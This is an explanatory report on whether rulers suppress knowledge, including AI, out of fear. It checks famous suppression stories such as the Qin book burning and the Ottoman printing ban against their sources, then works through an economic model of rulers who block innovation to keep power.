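# Would Leaders Suppress Computing or Other Knowledge Out of Fear? The Historical Record and the Case of Advanced AI

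## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Rulers have often tried to suppress knowledge by burning books, closing schools, outlawing machines and keeping scientific results secret. Some people now expect governments to suppress advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work usually requiring human intelligence, and some campaigners and lawmakers demand that they do. This report asks whether a society's leaders would suppress computing, or any other body of knowledge, because they fear it. Answering it means looking at history and making a forecast.

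The question asks what leaders would do, which is separate from what they should do. A person can think a ban on some technology wise and still doubt that any government will pass one. "Leaders" here includes kings, ruling parties, churches with their own courts, and elected parliaments. "Computing" covers every calculation by machine, from payroll to weather forecasts. Advanced AI is a small and expensive part of that, so a government could ban the most powerful AI systems without restricting payroll software.

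### An old question about machines

The idea of giving up machines out of fear is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863, Samuel Butler published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, asking New Zealanders to think seriously about what mechanical progress meant for the future of the human race. He developed the letter into the machine chapters of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. In the novel's invented country, a professor publishes a book proving that machines will supplant people, and the Erewhonians make "a clean sweep of all machinery" less than 271 years old and forbid all further inventions.

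In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) predicted that anyone who built thinking machines would meet "great opposition" from the religious, unless tolerance had grown a good deal since Galileo's day, and from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably wrong to worry.

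In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that progress towards machines more intelligent than people would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of them. He reasoned that each advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

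In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this "relinquishment" and saw it as the only realistic response to the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and molecule-sized machines, though Vinge had thought it hopeless. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable, and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

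Turing forecast opposition, Vinge forecast that opposition would fail, and Joy wanted it to succeed, but none of this settles whether leaders would attempt suppression. Butler comes nearest to describing an attempt, though in *Erewhon* the impulse comes from a public carried away by a book, not from a ruler. A long civil war follows, which by local account halves the population. The enemies of machinery fight with every modern weapon they can get, including some they invent, and Butler's joke makes roughly the same point as Vinge. Better evidence has to come from real leaders who had the chance to suppress something, including those who did not.

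### Six ways to suppress knowledge

In this report, suppression of knowledge means a deliberate act by those in power to stop people from learning, keeping, teaching or using something that can be known, whether a book, a recipe, a theorem or a manual skill. The definition excludes a craft that dies because nobody wants its products. It also excludes a company guarding a trade secret, unless the state orders the secrecy.

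Rulers can suppress knowledge in six ways, which are easier to tell apart with an example. Suppose a chemist in some kingdom discovers a new way to make explosives that are far stronger than gunpowder and as useful for mining as for war. The queen hears of it and is frightened.

She can destroy the records. Her soldiers burn the chemist's notebooks and every copy of the recipe, as officials of China's first emperor are said to have burned books under the Qin dynasty. But the chemist and the assistants still remember the method. She can forbid study, so that nobody may run the experiments or teach them. The knowledge is then lost when the people who hold it die, unless they break the law. Or she can forbid use. Anyone may still read the recipe in the library, but a miner who sets off a charge goes to prison. The knowledge survives intact, so a later king could change the law and have the explosive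 back within weeks.

The queen can also reserve the knowledge for the state. The chemist moves into the royal arsenal under an oath of secrecy and continues the work there, perhaps faster than before. A queen who fears the explosive in other hands but wants it for herself has good reason to choose this.

The remaining two acts are milder. Under licensing, a mine owner may buy a supply after registering, paying a fee and letting inspectors count the barrels. Ending support means that the queen closes the laboratory the crown has funded, but the chemist may continue with private money if it is available.

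Rulers can combine these. A queen who burns the notebooks will probably keep one copy in the arsenal. In Butler's *Erewhon*, the people combined several when they wrecked the more complicated machines, burned all the treatises on mechanics and outlawed new inventions. Fragments still survived, and some three centuries later, when the subject had become harmless, scholars collected them and worked out what each machine had been for.

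### Censorship, safety rules and neglect

The concept closest to suppression is censorship of opinion. The queen censors opinion if she jails a pamphleteer for writing that she is unfit to own the explosive, and suppresses knowledge if she jails the same person for printing the recipe. Many statements convey knowledge and also reflect on her rule. For example, a report that the arsenal blew up last spring and killed forty people states a fact that also embarrasses the crown.

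Ordinary safety regulation governs how people use what they know. A rule that barrels must stand a hundred paces from any house leaves the recipe public and lets the mines keep working. Licensing is also a safety rule if any competent mine owner can get a permit, but if officials turn nearly everyone away, the queen has in effect forbidden use. The share of applications they refuse is therefore better evidence of which it is than the title of the law.

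Neglect is harder to separate from suppression, because in both cases people go without a technology they could have had. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects many such cases. Its subject is technological restraint, which means a decision to delay, give up or never build a technology that seemed attainable. Some of the cases have nothing to do with anyone in power. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up the loom, appeared in 1733, seemingly because nobody had thought of it earlier. Research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, may have lost decades because early money and hardware went to a rival approach. In England, inventors and investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. That belief had the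 same effect as a ban, but the case falls outside the definition of suppression because no ruler had acted.

Restraint and suppression overlap, but they are not the same. By the count in the Verfassungsblog essay, states began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them, but a government can drop its own bomb project without stopping anyone from learning physics. Maas also argues that people looking back undercount restraint, because they remember weapons that exist better than projects that never got past planning, and they easily assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. That seems right, but it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a missing technology as proof that a ruler was afraid of it. To call a case suppression, a historian needs to identify the decision and the people who made it, and to call it suppression out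 of fear, the historian also needs some evidence of what those people feared.

### The four fears

The queen's alarm could be any of four fears. She may fear losing power, because a rebellious baron could use the new explosive to bring down her castle walls. She may fear unrest among displaced workers, because quarrymen whose picks are no longer needed could riot. She may fear for official doctrine, if the priests who crowned her teach that only the gods can make thunder. Or she may fear the harm the knowledge could do, such as one angry man setting off a barrel of the explosive in a crowded market square.

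The fear a ruler announces may not be the one that drives the decision. Danger to the public is the easiest fear to admit, so a queen who is mainly afraid of her barons will still give speeches about explosions in market squares. What she does with the explosive afterwards is a useful check. Her stated concern for the public becomes more believable if she bans the explosive for everyone, including her own arsenal, but not if she bans it only for the barons.

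Turing's forecast included two of these fears, fear for doctrine and fear for jobs. But he had religious believers and intellectuals in mind, and their opposition would have become suppression only if a government had acted for them.

### The AI terms

Programmers write ordinary software rule by rule. Developers of modern AI instead build a *model*, a large network of simple calculating units, and let it pick up patterns from examples. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*, and *training* sets these weights. The model produces an output, an algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. The main stage takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*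 (2026), by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers, which anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Engineers count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication, though people also use the word loosely for the chips themselves. Developers used to improve models mostly by making them larger and training them for longer. Since about the start of 2025, more of the gains have come from refinements after the main training stage and from letting a model calculate for longer on each problem.

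A government that wanted to suppress AI would have three different targets: the published methods, the files of weights, and the chips. The queen's soldiers could burn notebooks, but a file of weights may have copies on thousands of machines in other countries. Chips are physical objects, and the largest training runs need a great many of them at once.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change over time. Rules for such models have to specify which ones they cover. A bill in the US Senate sets the threshold for an "advanced" system at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, uses capability instead and sets no compute threshold.

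Officials can check a count of calculations fairly easily, but developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a shortcut called distillation, and get much of the large model's skill with far less calculation. A test of capability would catch the small model, provided somebody designs a good test and the developer accepts the result. The Erewhonians, who drew their line by age, had similar trouble deciding whether their ban should cover the mangle.

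*Superintelligence* means AI that surpasses people in most or all kinds of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good argued that because designing machines takes intelligence, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This repeated improvement is the part of his argument that alarms people most. *Artificial general intelligence* requires only that a system equal people on all or almost all mental tasks.

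Legal definitions can set the threshold lower still. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the word to any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and to any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that by the end of 2025 leading systems matched experts in examinations from law to chemistry but still failed at some basic tasks. If "a broad range" is read loosely, the ban could cover commercial models that fall well short of anything Good had in mind.

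## Famous stories of knowledge-hating rulers, checked against the sources

Arguments about whether leaders suppress knowledge tend to cite the same few stories, such as an emperor burning books, a caliph using a library's books to heat the public baths, or a sultan outlawing the printing press. Six of these stories are famous enough to shape what people expect of governments today, but the sources support some much better than others.

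The same checks apply to all of these stories. One is how soon the story was written down, because a chronicler working a century later may only be repeating gossip. Another is what the writer gained. Suppose the queen with the explosives loses her throne, and a historician paid by her successor writes that she burned libraries. He may be right, but he would probably have written it even if it were false. A third check is evidence of enforcement, since a real ban leaves prisoners, seized goods and complaints from people whose business suffered. The last is whether something other than fear, such as cost or a lack of customers, could explain the same facts. A missing decree proves little by itself, because most old paperwork has perished, and a writer's silence is evidence only if he had good reason to mention the event.

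### The Qin book burning

In 221 BCE the king of Qin finished conquering the other Chinese states, became the First Emperor, and standardised the new empire's script, coinage, weights and measures. In 213 BCE, according to the historian Sima Qian, his chancellor Li Si proposed making opinion uniform too. Officials would burn every state history except Qin's, and private owners of the *Classic of Poetry*, the *Book of Documents* and the writings of the philosophical schools would have to hand them over for burning. Anyone who discussed the *Poetry* or the *Documents* would be executed in public, and anyone who used the past to criticise the present would be executed along with his family. Anyone who still had the books after thirty days would be tattooed and sent to forced labour on the Great Wall.

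Li Si's ban exempted practical knowledge. People could keep books on medicine, divination, agriculture and forestry, and court scholars responsible for the forbidden books could keep those. Anyone who wanted to study the law had to learn it from an official. Li Si worried that readers would find good kings in the old books and think less of the present one, which is a fear of losing power. His remedy was to destroy records, forbid study and reserve knowledge to the state.

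Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the Han dynasty, which had replaced the Qin. In *Burying the Scholars Alive*, a study of how the legend grew, Neininger points to an earlier account by Jia Yi, a Han scholar who died in 169 BCE. Jia Yi wrote that the First Emperor had burned the philosophers' books to make the people ignorant. Some of his older contemporaries could remember Qin rule, so inventing the burning would have been risky. But Jia Yi was also warning a Han emperor against harsh government. Neininger sums up such scholars' message to their rulers: "If you take our life, Heaven will take the life of your dynasty."

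Later scholars had a more practical stake in the story, because two rival schools made claims that were worth little unless a great many books had disappeared. One argued that, because of the burning, it had to restore Confucius's teaching from oral tradition and "secret words", which let it treat the texts as it liked. The other claimed to own manuscripts that Confucius's descendants had hidden in a wall of the family house.

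Two modern historians doubt that the classics suffered badly. Michael Nylan notes that the Qin court employed specialists in the *Poetry* and the *Documents*, whose copies the exemption would have covered. She suggests that the story may have grown out of the destruction of the Qin palace a few years later. Martin Kern adds that Qin and early Han authors often quote both books, which would be odd if officials had wiped them out.

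Most of the historical writing of the states that Qin had conquered did disappear. Li Si's order and the palace fire would each explain that loss, and the two explanations are compatible. If officials burned the copies in private hands, the palace held the last ones, and the rebels who sacked the capital destroyed those unintentionally. Neininger accepts the book burning as a real event, and that still seems the best reading, though the burning was less effective against the classics than against the histories.

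The second half of the legend, in which the emperor buries 460 Confucian scholars alive, has much weaker support. In Sima Qian's account, the emperor had paid magicians to find him an elixir of immortality. Two of them fled with most of the money, and he punished the colleagues they left behind. Only one remark, attributed to the emperor's eldest son, connects the victims with Confucius. The verb for their punishment, *keng*, simply means "to kill" elsewhere in Sima Qian's work. More than a century later, a court scholar named Wei Hong added the burial. In his version, the emperor has a pumpkin grown in a warm valley in winter, invites some 700 scholars to discuss it, and then releases a hidden mechanism that fills the valley with earth.

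Neininger's argument that the killings were a later invention relies on Lu Jia, who had lived under the Qin and listed its crimes for the first Han emperor without mentioning any murdered scholars. This evidence is weak because Lu Jia does not mention the burning of the books either, an omission Neininger excuses on the ground that Lu Jia may have had some sympathy with a ruler who disliked dissent. Neininger also traces the Confucian version to a preface by Kong Anguo, a descendant of Confucius in the second century BCE. Most specialists now think this preface was forged around the fourth century CE, which would fit Kern's finding that the phrase "burning the books and executing the Confucians" first appears around then. Whichever date is right, the men in Sima Qian's story died because they had cheated or slandered the emperor, so their deaths are weak evidence of his attitude to learning.

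### Caliph Omar and the library of Alexandria

Arab forces under the general Amr ibn al-As took Alexandria in 642. In the story, a learned Christian called John the Grammarian asks Amr for the books of the royal library, and Amr writes to the caliph, Omar, for instructions. Omar replies that if the books agree with the Quran they are unnecessary, and if they disagree with it they are harmful, so Amr should destroy them. Amr hands them out as fuel to the city's 4,000 bathhouses, which take six months to burn them.

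No surviving text mentions the story until more than five centuries after the conquest. The physician Abd al-Latif al-Baghdadi refers to the burning in passing in about 1200, and the Egyptian scholar Ibn al-Qifti, who died in 1248, gives the full tale. John of Nikiu, an Egyptian bishop with little affection for the conquerors, described the conquest within about fifty years and left the library out, which counts against the story. John the Grammarian was a real philosopher, but he seems to have died around 570, some seventy years too early to have met Amr. Alfred Butler, who examined the story in his 1902 history of the Arab conquest of Egypt, also thought that a library partly on parchment would have made poor fuel for the baths.

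The great library of Alexandria was probably gone before Amr arrived. Julius Caesar's troops started a fire in the harbour in 48 BCE that destroyed some of the city's books. In about 391 a Christian crowd demolished the Serapeum, the temple that had housed a smaller "daughter" collection. Writers of that period either do not mention books there or speak of them in the past tense.

If nothing happened, someone invented the story, and the historian Bernard Lewis suggested a motive. Saladin, who ended the rule of the Fatimid caliphs in Egypt in 1171, broke up and sold their libraries, which he considered heretical. A story that the revered Omar had done something worse would have helped justify this, and Ibn al-Qifti worked for Saladin's dynasty. Lewis's explanation is a guess, but it fits the dates. None of the six acts took place in this case.

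### Tiberius and the unbreakable glass

The earliest version of the unbreakable glass story appears in a comic novel, Petronius's *Satyricon*, written in about the 60s CE, some thirty years after the emperor Tiberius died. A craftsman brings "Caesar" a glass bowl and lets it fall. The bowl dents instead of breaking, and he taps it back into shape with a little hammer. The emperor asks whether anyone else knows the method. When he hears that nobody does, he orders the man's execution, because if the method became known, gold would be worth no more than mud. The speaker is Trimalchio, a rich and ignorant former slave who has just told his dinner guests that Hannibal captured Troy, so Petronius doesn't present him as a reliable source.

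Pliny the Elder, writing in the 70s, placed the invention in the reign of Tiberius and said the authorities destroyed the workshop to protect the prices of copper, silver and gold. He warned that people had long repeated the story without being sure of it. Early in the third century, the historian Cassius Dio made the inventor an architect who had straightened a leaning portico in Rome, and gave the emperor's motive as envy. The three authors disagree about the inventor's trade and about why he suffered. Tiberius was also an easy target for such stories, because most of the senators and courtiers who shaped his reputation loathed him.

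Archaeologists have found no Roman glass that dents when cold, but the best argument against the story is the enormous amount of ordinary Roman glass they have found. Glassblowing had recently made drinking cups cheap, and Pliny remarks that people had given up gold and silver cups for glass ones. If emperors feared that glass would bring down the value of metal, they had reason to suppress ordinary glass, and they didn't. The tale looks like a joke about that change in fashion, or a rumour that grew out of it, and there is no reason to count it as suppression.

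### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven fleets under the eunuch admiral Zheng He as far as India, Arabia and East Africa, then ended the voyages. In the popular version, China's rulers abandoned seafaring and burned the logbooks so that nobody could repeat them.

Records from the period clearly show that the Ming court stopped paying for Zheng He's voyages, but it is less clear whether anyone burned the logbooks. The usual source for the story is a book on foreign countries that Yan Congjian, an official, finished in 1574. In his account, the emperor asked to see the old files on the voyages about a century earlier, but Liu Daxia, a middle-ranking official at the Ministry of War, got to them first and hid them. Liu then told his minister that the voyages had wasted money, grain and lives, and that even if the files still existed, they should be destroyed.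 In a retelling from the early seventeenth century, Liu burns them himself.

The dynasty's official history contains a suspiciously similar anecdote, in which Liu hides files about an old war in Vietnam to stop an ambitious eunuch from starting a new one. He may have hidden files twice, but it seems just as likely that one story turned into the other. Both flatter the scholar-officials, who despised the eunuchs at court and wrote most of the books.

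Knowledge of Zheng He's voyages survived. Ma Huan, Fei Xin and Gong Zhen, who all sailed with him, wrote accounts that still exist, and a military handbook from the 1620s includes a sailing chart of the route. The Ming ban on private overseas trade does not explain why the voyages ended, because the dynasty's founder imposed it in 1371, more than thirty years before the first fleet left.

Money explains the end of the Ming treasure voyages better than fear of knowledge does. The fleets cost a great deal, and officials complained about them throughout. The court had moved to Beijing, closer to the Mongol frontier and its wars, and the rebuilt Grand Canal could carry grain north without seagoing ships. The court clearly stopped supporting the voyages, but it is less clear that the official Liu Daxia destroyed their records. If he did, he was defying his emperor, which is close to the opposite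 of a ruler suppressing knowledge.

### The Ottoman ban on printing

The most influential of the six stories today is about the Ottoman Empire. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, told it at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023 (Hetzner 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In his version, calligraphers ask Sultan Selim I to save their jobs, and religious scholars warn that people will print false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers admit that they do not know what the printing press will do, and propose to ban it, watch what happens to other societies, and then reconsider. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," Al Olama said, and the Middle East went without it for 200 years. He wanted governments to avoid doing the same with AI.

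The story of the Ottoman ban on printing contains much of what people now say about AI. The historian Kathryn Schwartz went looking for the decree. Blair (2023), who taught her, recalls that the search began when Schwartz was working through a graduate reading list and found a passing reference to a sultan's ban of 1485. Schwartz knew many Ottoman decrees but had never come across this one.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Schwartz traced the claim that they did through several centuries of authors who copied one another. She found two genuine decrees about printing, and neither is a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two Italian merchants who imported books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, after people broke open their shipments and took the goods for little or no payment. In 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam, permission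 to print in Istanbul.

The alleged ban goes back to André Thevet, a French friar who wrote in 1584 that Bayezid II had forbidden the Turks to use printed books in 1483, on pain of death, and that Selim I had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet cited no document, and Blair describes him as colourful and unreliable. He had travelled in the region but knew no Arabic, and a man who had ghostwritten one of his books sued him for the credit. In the same passage, he claims that Armenians wrote their books only by hand, but *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) records an Armenian press in Istanbul between 1567 and 1569. Jewish exiles from Spain had probably been printing there since 1493.

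Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who spent years among the Ottomans and was their prisoner for a time, contradicted the story. He wrote that the Turks did not print their own books because they wanted to protect the livelihood of copyists, and that the common belief in a prohibition was wrong. His count of 90,000 copyists in Istanbul alone looks far too high, but he spoke Turkish and owned a printing house, so he is a better witness than Thevet.

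Schwartz also explains why such a poorly supported claim lasted so long. European authors liked it because it made the Ottomans look backward. Nineteenth-century Ottoman historians used the delay in adopting printing to argue for limiting the power of religion. By the twentieth century the ban was in textbooks, and a Princeton University newsletter (2009) still presented the edicts of 1485 and 1515 as fact. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) builds an economic model of rulers' legitimacy around the long wait for official permission to print.

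Writers disagree about whether Schwartz has disproved the Ottoman ban on printing. *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East* (Blair and Zeghal, 2025) credits her with showing that there never was a ban. Her own abstract, quoted at the start of Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, claims only that the sources available today do not support one. In *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), a blog post he later updated in reply to her article, Pearse accepts that Thevet is a poor source. He objects that nobody knows how many decrees from that period have survived, so the lack of a surviving ban may mean little. The Turks had turned down foreigners' offers to set up presses, and no Muslim press existed before 1727. Pearse considers this a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

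Pearse's argument proves less than he thinks, because a society can do without a technology that nobody has forbidden. Sabev's evidence is a bigger problem for Schwartz. Sabev agrees that the archives contain no trace of the two edicts, but several people who had been to Istanbul reported a narrower rule. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was there in the late 1540s, wrote that the city's Jewish printers could not print in Arabic type. A Czech traveller reported the same thing decades later. In 1634 the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman, who was planning a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, wrote in a letter that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type. His letter is stronger evidence than the travellers' accounts, because he was explaining a practical problem with his own project and had no reason to make the Ottomans look foolish.

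Ottoman officials did police what people printed. The Venetian printer Paganino Paganini, who produced an error-filled Quran in 1537–38, spent a short time in prison there for trying to sell it without permission. In 1701 the authorities closed an Armenian press that had printed Catholic works but left the other Armenian printers alone, reasoning that printing was an old custom among them. Soldiers wrecked a Greek press in January 1628. Princeton University's newsletter attributes this to the soldiers' dislike of innovation, whereas Sabev describes Jesuit missionaries, backed by the French embassy, persuading the court that the press was hostile to Islam. In 1872 officials still cited a rule against printing or trading in the Quran, two years before the state approved its own printed edition. Reese cites the scholar J. R. Osborn's suggestion that any ban may have covered only certain kinds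 of text, which fits these cases well.

Weak demand for printed books and a lack of skilled printers also kept Muslims from printing. In the 1590s the Medici family's press in Rome printed Avicenna's medical textbook and two other scholarly works in Arabic, but few copies sold. An eighteenth-century inventory still listed 810 copies of the Avicenna and 1,967 of a commentary on Euclid. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw the printed Avicenna in an Istanbul bookshop. The bookseller could not sell it, even though his handwritten copies of the same work cost much more. Readers could already get manuscripts from libraries, auctions and a busy second-hand trade. Müteferrika wrote in 1726 that Ottoman statesmen had often considered setting up a press but had lacked people who knew the craft.

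*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes a group of tax receipts from the 1690s, printed in Arabic script from wooden blocks. The government may have ordered them after a tax reform, or forgers may have made them. If the government did order them, it had no objection to the technique itself.

Müteferrika's licence allowed him to print dictionaries, histories and books on medicine, astronomy and geography, but nothing on religious law, theology, the traditions of the Prophet or the interpretation of the Quran. Four religious scholars were to oversee the proofreading. Istanbul's presses produced only about 13,000 copies between 1727 and 1800, with long gaps in production. This suggests that a ban had not been the main obstacle to printing, but the evidence is not conclusive because the licence excluded the religious books that many readers wanted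 most.

The fear for jobs in Al Olama's version has some support. Besides Marsigli, the Austrian baron Joseph von Petrasch reported in 1747 that scribes and scholars had blocked a plan for a press in the second half of the seventeenth century. But members of both groups later worked in printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars ran and staffed the official press in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and that calligraphers helped design its type and pages. Its evidence begins after the licence, so it doesn't show what earlier scholars and scribes wanted in 1515.

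None of these witnesses describes cautious advisers who wanted to ban the press and see how other societies fared with it. This part of Al Olama's story bears most obviously on AI, and it seems to have no source. In the documented case, the state regulated content as part of the permission that let Muslim printing begin.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin wrote that the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603, brought the gunsmiths under central control and gave them fewer and fewer orders. In his account, the warrior class went back to the sword, which it considered nobler, and Japan kept to it until American warships arrived in the 1850s.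 Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons, and offered Japan as proof that a people can give up a weapon it already has.

Perrin's account has a different weakness from the others. Records from the time are plentiful, and the shoguns did restrict guns, but Perrin looked mainly at warriors. David Howell, a historian of Japan, looked at villages in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) and found that guns stayed common there throughout the period. Farmers used them to shoot or frighten off the boar and deer that ate their crops. Officials registered many of these guns and occasionally confiscated those without a permit. In 1687 the shogun Tsunayoshi ordered a national survey of guns, which would have been unnecessary if the government had eliminated them.

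Part of Perrin's account holds up against Howell's evidence. Japanese gunmaking did stagnate, and armies that had led the world in massed musket fire in 1575 still had matchlocks in 1850. This was mostly because of peace. After the shogunate put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries, and no foreign enemy came to take advantage of its outdated weapons. Warriors still kept guns in castle armouries and studied gunnery in specialist schools. The shoguns licensed guns, mainly to keep order, but nobody gave up the knowledge of how to make or use them. Perrin's example is less encouraging for people hoping for nuclear disarmament than he intended, because the Tokugawa let their arsenals age only after they had beaten their rivals.

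| Story | First surviving account | Signs of enforcement | What else explains the facts | Act that took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin book burning, 213 BCE | Within about 45 years | Rival states' histories largely vanished; the classics did not | The later palace fire; the emperor's quarrel with his magicians | Destroying records, forbidding study, reserving knowledge to the state |
| Omar and the library of Alexandria, 642 | More than 500 years later | None | The library had probably gone centuries earlier | None |
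| Tiberius and unbreakable glass, 14–37 CE | About 30 years later, in a comic novel | None | A joke or rumour about cheap glass | None |
| End of the Ming voyages, 1433 | Records of the time for the end of the voyages; about a century for the lost files | No more fleets; several sailors' accounts survive | Cost and the northern frontier | Ending support; perhaps one official's destruction of files |
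| Ottoman ban on printing, 1483 or 1515 | About a century later | Action against printed Qurans and some Christian presses; no sign of a general ban | Weak demand, a shortage of printers, a strong manuscript trade | Probably forbidding use for Arabic type and some religious books; licensing from 1727 |
| Tokugawa Japan and guns, from 1603 | Records of the time for the controls; 1979 for Perrin's thesis | Registration and confiscation, with guns still common in villages | Two centuries of peace | Licensing |

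## Fear of losing power

Li Si's book burning cost the First Emperor very little money. Old histories bring in no revenue, so a ruler who thinks they encourage disloyalty can burn them without becoming poorer. But a useful machine gives his subjects more income for him to tax, so a ruler who rejects one must be protecting something he values more than that money.

In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, a 2002 working paper published in a journal in 2006, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block a useful innovation because it makes their own removal more likely. They call this the political replacement effect. A ruler benefits from the extra taxes an innovation brings only if he is still in power to collect them. His subjects could promise him a generous pension in case the innovation leads to his removal, but once he has lost power he can't make them pay.

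### The order of moves

The queen with the new explosive can play the ruler. Suppose that letting miners use it would raise the kingdom's output by a tenth. Each round of the model then goes like this:

1. The queen decides whether to allow the explosive.
2. Chance sets the cost of replacing her, and the citizens learn what it is.
3. The citizens keep her or replace her, whichever leaves them better off.
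4. If they replace her, the new ruler decides whether to allow the explosive.
5. Whoever now rules sets the tax.

The ruler always sets the highest tax that won't make people hide their work from the collector. A ruler who loses power gets nothing from then on. A new ruler always allows the explosive, because he decides just after the citizens have installed him, when they can't yet remove him.

Three quantities determine what the queen does:

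- α (alpha) is the gain from innovation. Output afterwards is α times what it was before, so here α is 1.1.
- μ (mu) is the incumbency advantage, or how costly it is for citizens to replace the present ruler. More exactly, it is the average cost of replacing a ruler who has allowed the innovation, as a share of output. At μ = 0 the citizens would on average lose nothing by trying someone else.
- γ (gamma) is how far innovation erodes that advantage. The average cost of replacing a ruler who has blocked the innovation is γ times μ. If γ is 1, innovation doesn't affect her safety. If γ is 2, allowing the explosive halves the average cost of getting rid of her.

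The actual cost varies randomly by up to 0.5 above or below its average, and every value in that range is equally likely. A negative cost means the queen is so incompetent that removing her is a gain in itself.

If the queen has allowed the explosive, a new ruler can offer the citizens nothing extra, so they remove her only when the cost is below zero. Her chance of surviving the round is therefore 1/2 + μ. If she has forbidden it, a new ruler would bring them the missing tenth, so they remove her whenever replacing her costs less than that. Her chance of survival is then 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1). She allows the explosive when

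α · P[1/2 + μ] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)]

where P keeps each chance between 0 and 1. On the left is her chance of surviving if she allows it, multiplied by the larger economy she would then be taxing. On the right is her chance of surviving if she refuses, with the old economy counted as 1. The tax rate and her patience both drop out, because they affect the two sides equally.

The argument depends on γ being greater than 1, meaning that innovation weakens rulers. Otherwise they would have no reason to block it, since citizens like a ruler who makes them richer. In their May 2002 revision of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson give three reasons why innovation might weaken a ruler. New wealth often goes to rivals, who can use it to fight for power, as factory owners did in the nineteenth century. Innovation can also change where threats arise. A king with ten garrisons and two rebellious provinces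 can put five garrisons in each, but if a new industry could stir up any of his ten provinces, he has to put one in each. Finally, a ruler who has lasted is probably good at governing the country as it is, but he can't be sure he would govern a changed country as well.

### Who blocks and who doesn't

With α = 1.1, γ = 2 and μ = 0.2, the queen has a 70 per cent chance of survival if she allows the explosive and an 80 per cent chance if she forbids it. Allowing it would make the economy 10 per cent larger, but 0.70 × 1.1 = 0.77, which is less than 0.80, so she forbids it. She gives up that extra output every year she rules to raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points.

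With these numbers, she blocks the explosive whenever μ lies between about 0.17 and 0.41, and allows it outside that range. A very weak queen allows it because, if she blocked it, citizens would quickly replace her with someone who would allow it. At μ = 0.05, allowing it raises her chances from 50 to 55 per cent. A very strong queen allows it because she is secure enough to take the risk. The ruler most likely to block is fairly secure under present arrangements and has reason to think change would end them.

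If the explosive raised output by 20 per cent instead of 10, no queen would block it at γ = 2, however secure or insecure she was, because the blocking range disappears once the gain passes about 19 per cent. At γ = 3, where the innovation is more dangerous to her, she would block a 20 per cent gain when μ lies between 0.17 and 0.33. So a ruler will find a very profitable technology hard to refuse unless it also severely threatens her position, and she will most readily give up innovations that bring little money and some trouble.

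### Foreign enemies

A foreign enemy gives the queen another way to lose her throne. In an extension of the model, a neighbouring country may invade in the next round, and an invasion ends her rule. Whether it succeeds depends on luck, on how severe the threat is (φ), on how advanced the neighbour is (δ), and on how much her own kingdom produces. Because a richer kingdom is harder to conquer, the explosive now protects her as well as endangering her. She allows it when

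α · P[1/2 + μ] · P[α/(φδ)] ≥ P[1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)] · P[1/(φδ)]

The added terms are her chances of escaping invasion with and without the explosive. If φδ is 1.25, these are 0.88 and 0.80. At μ = 0.2 the comparison becomes 0.68 for allowing the explosive against 0.64 for blocking it, so the queen who blocked it in peacetime now allows it. She would do the same against a much weaker enemy, for example if blocking carried a 4 per cent risk of invasion and allowing carried none.

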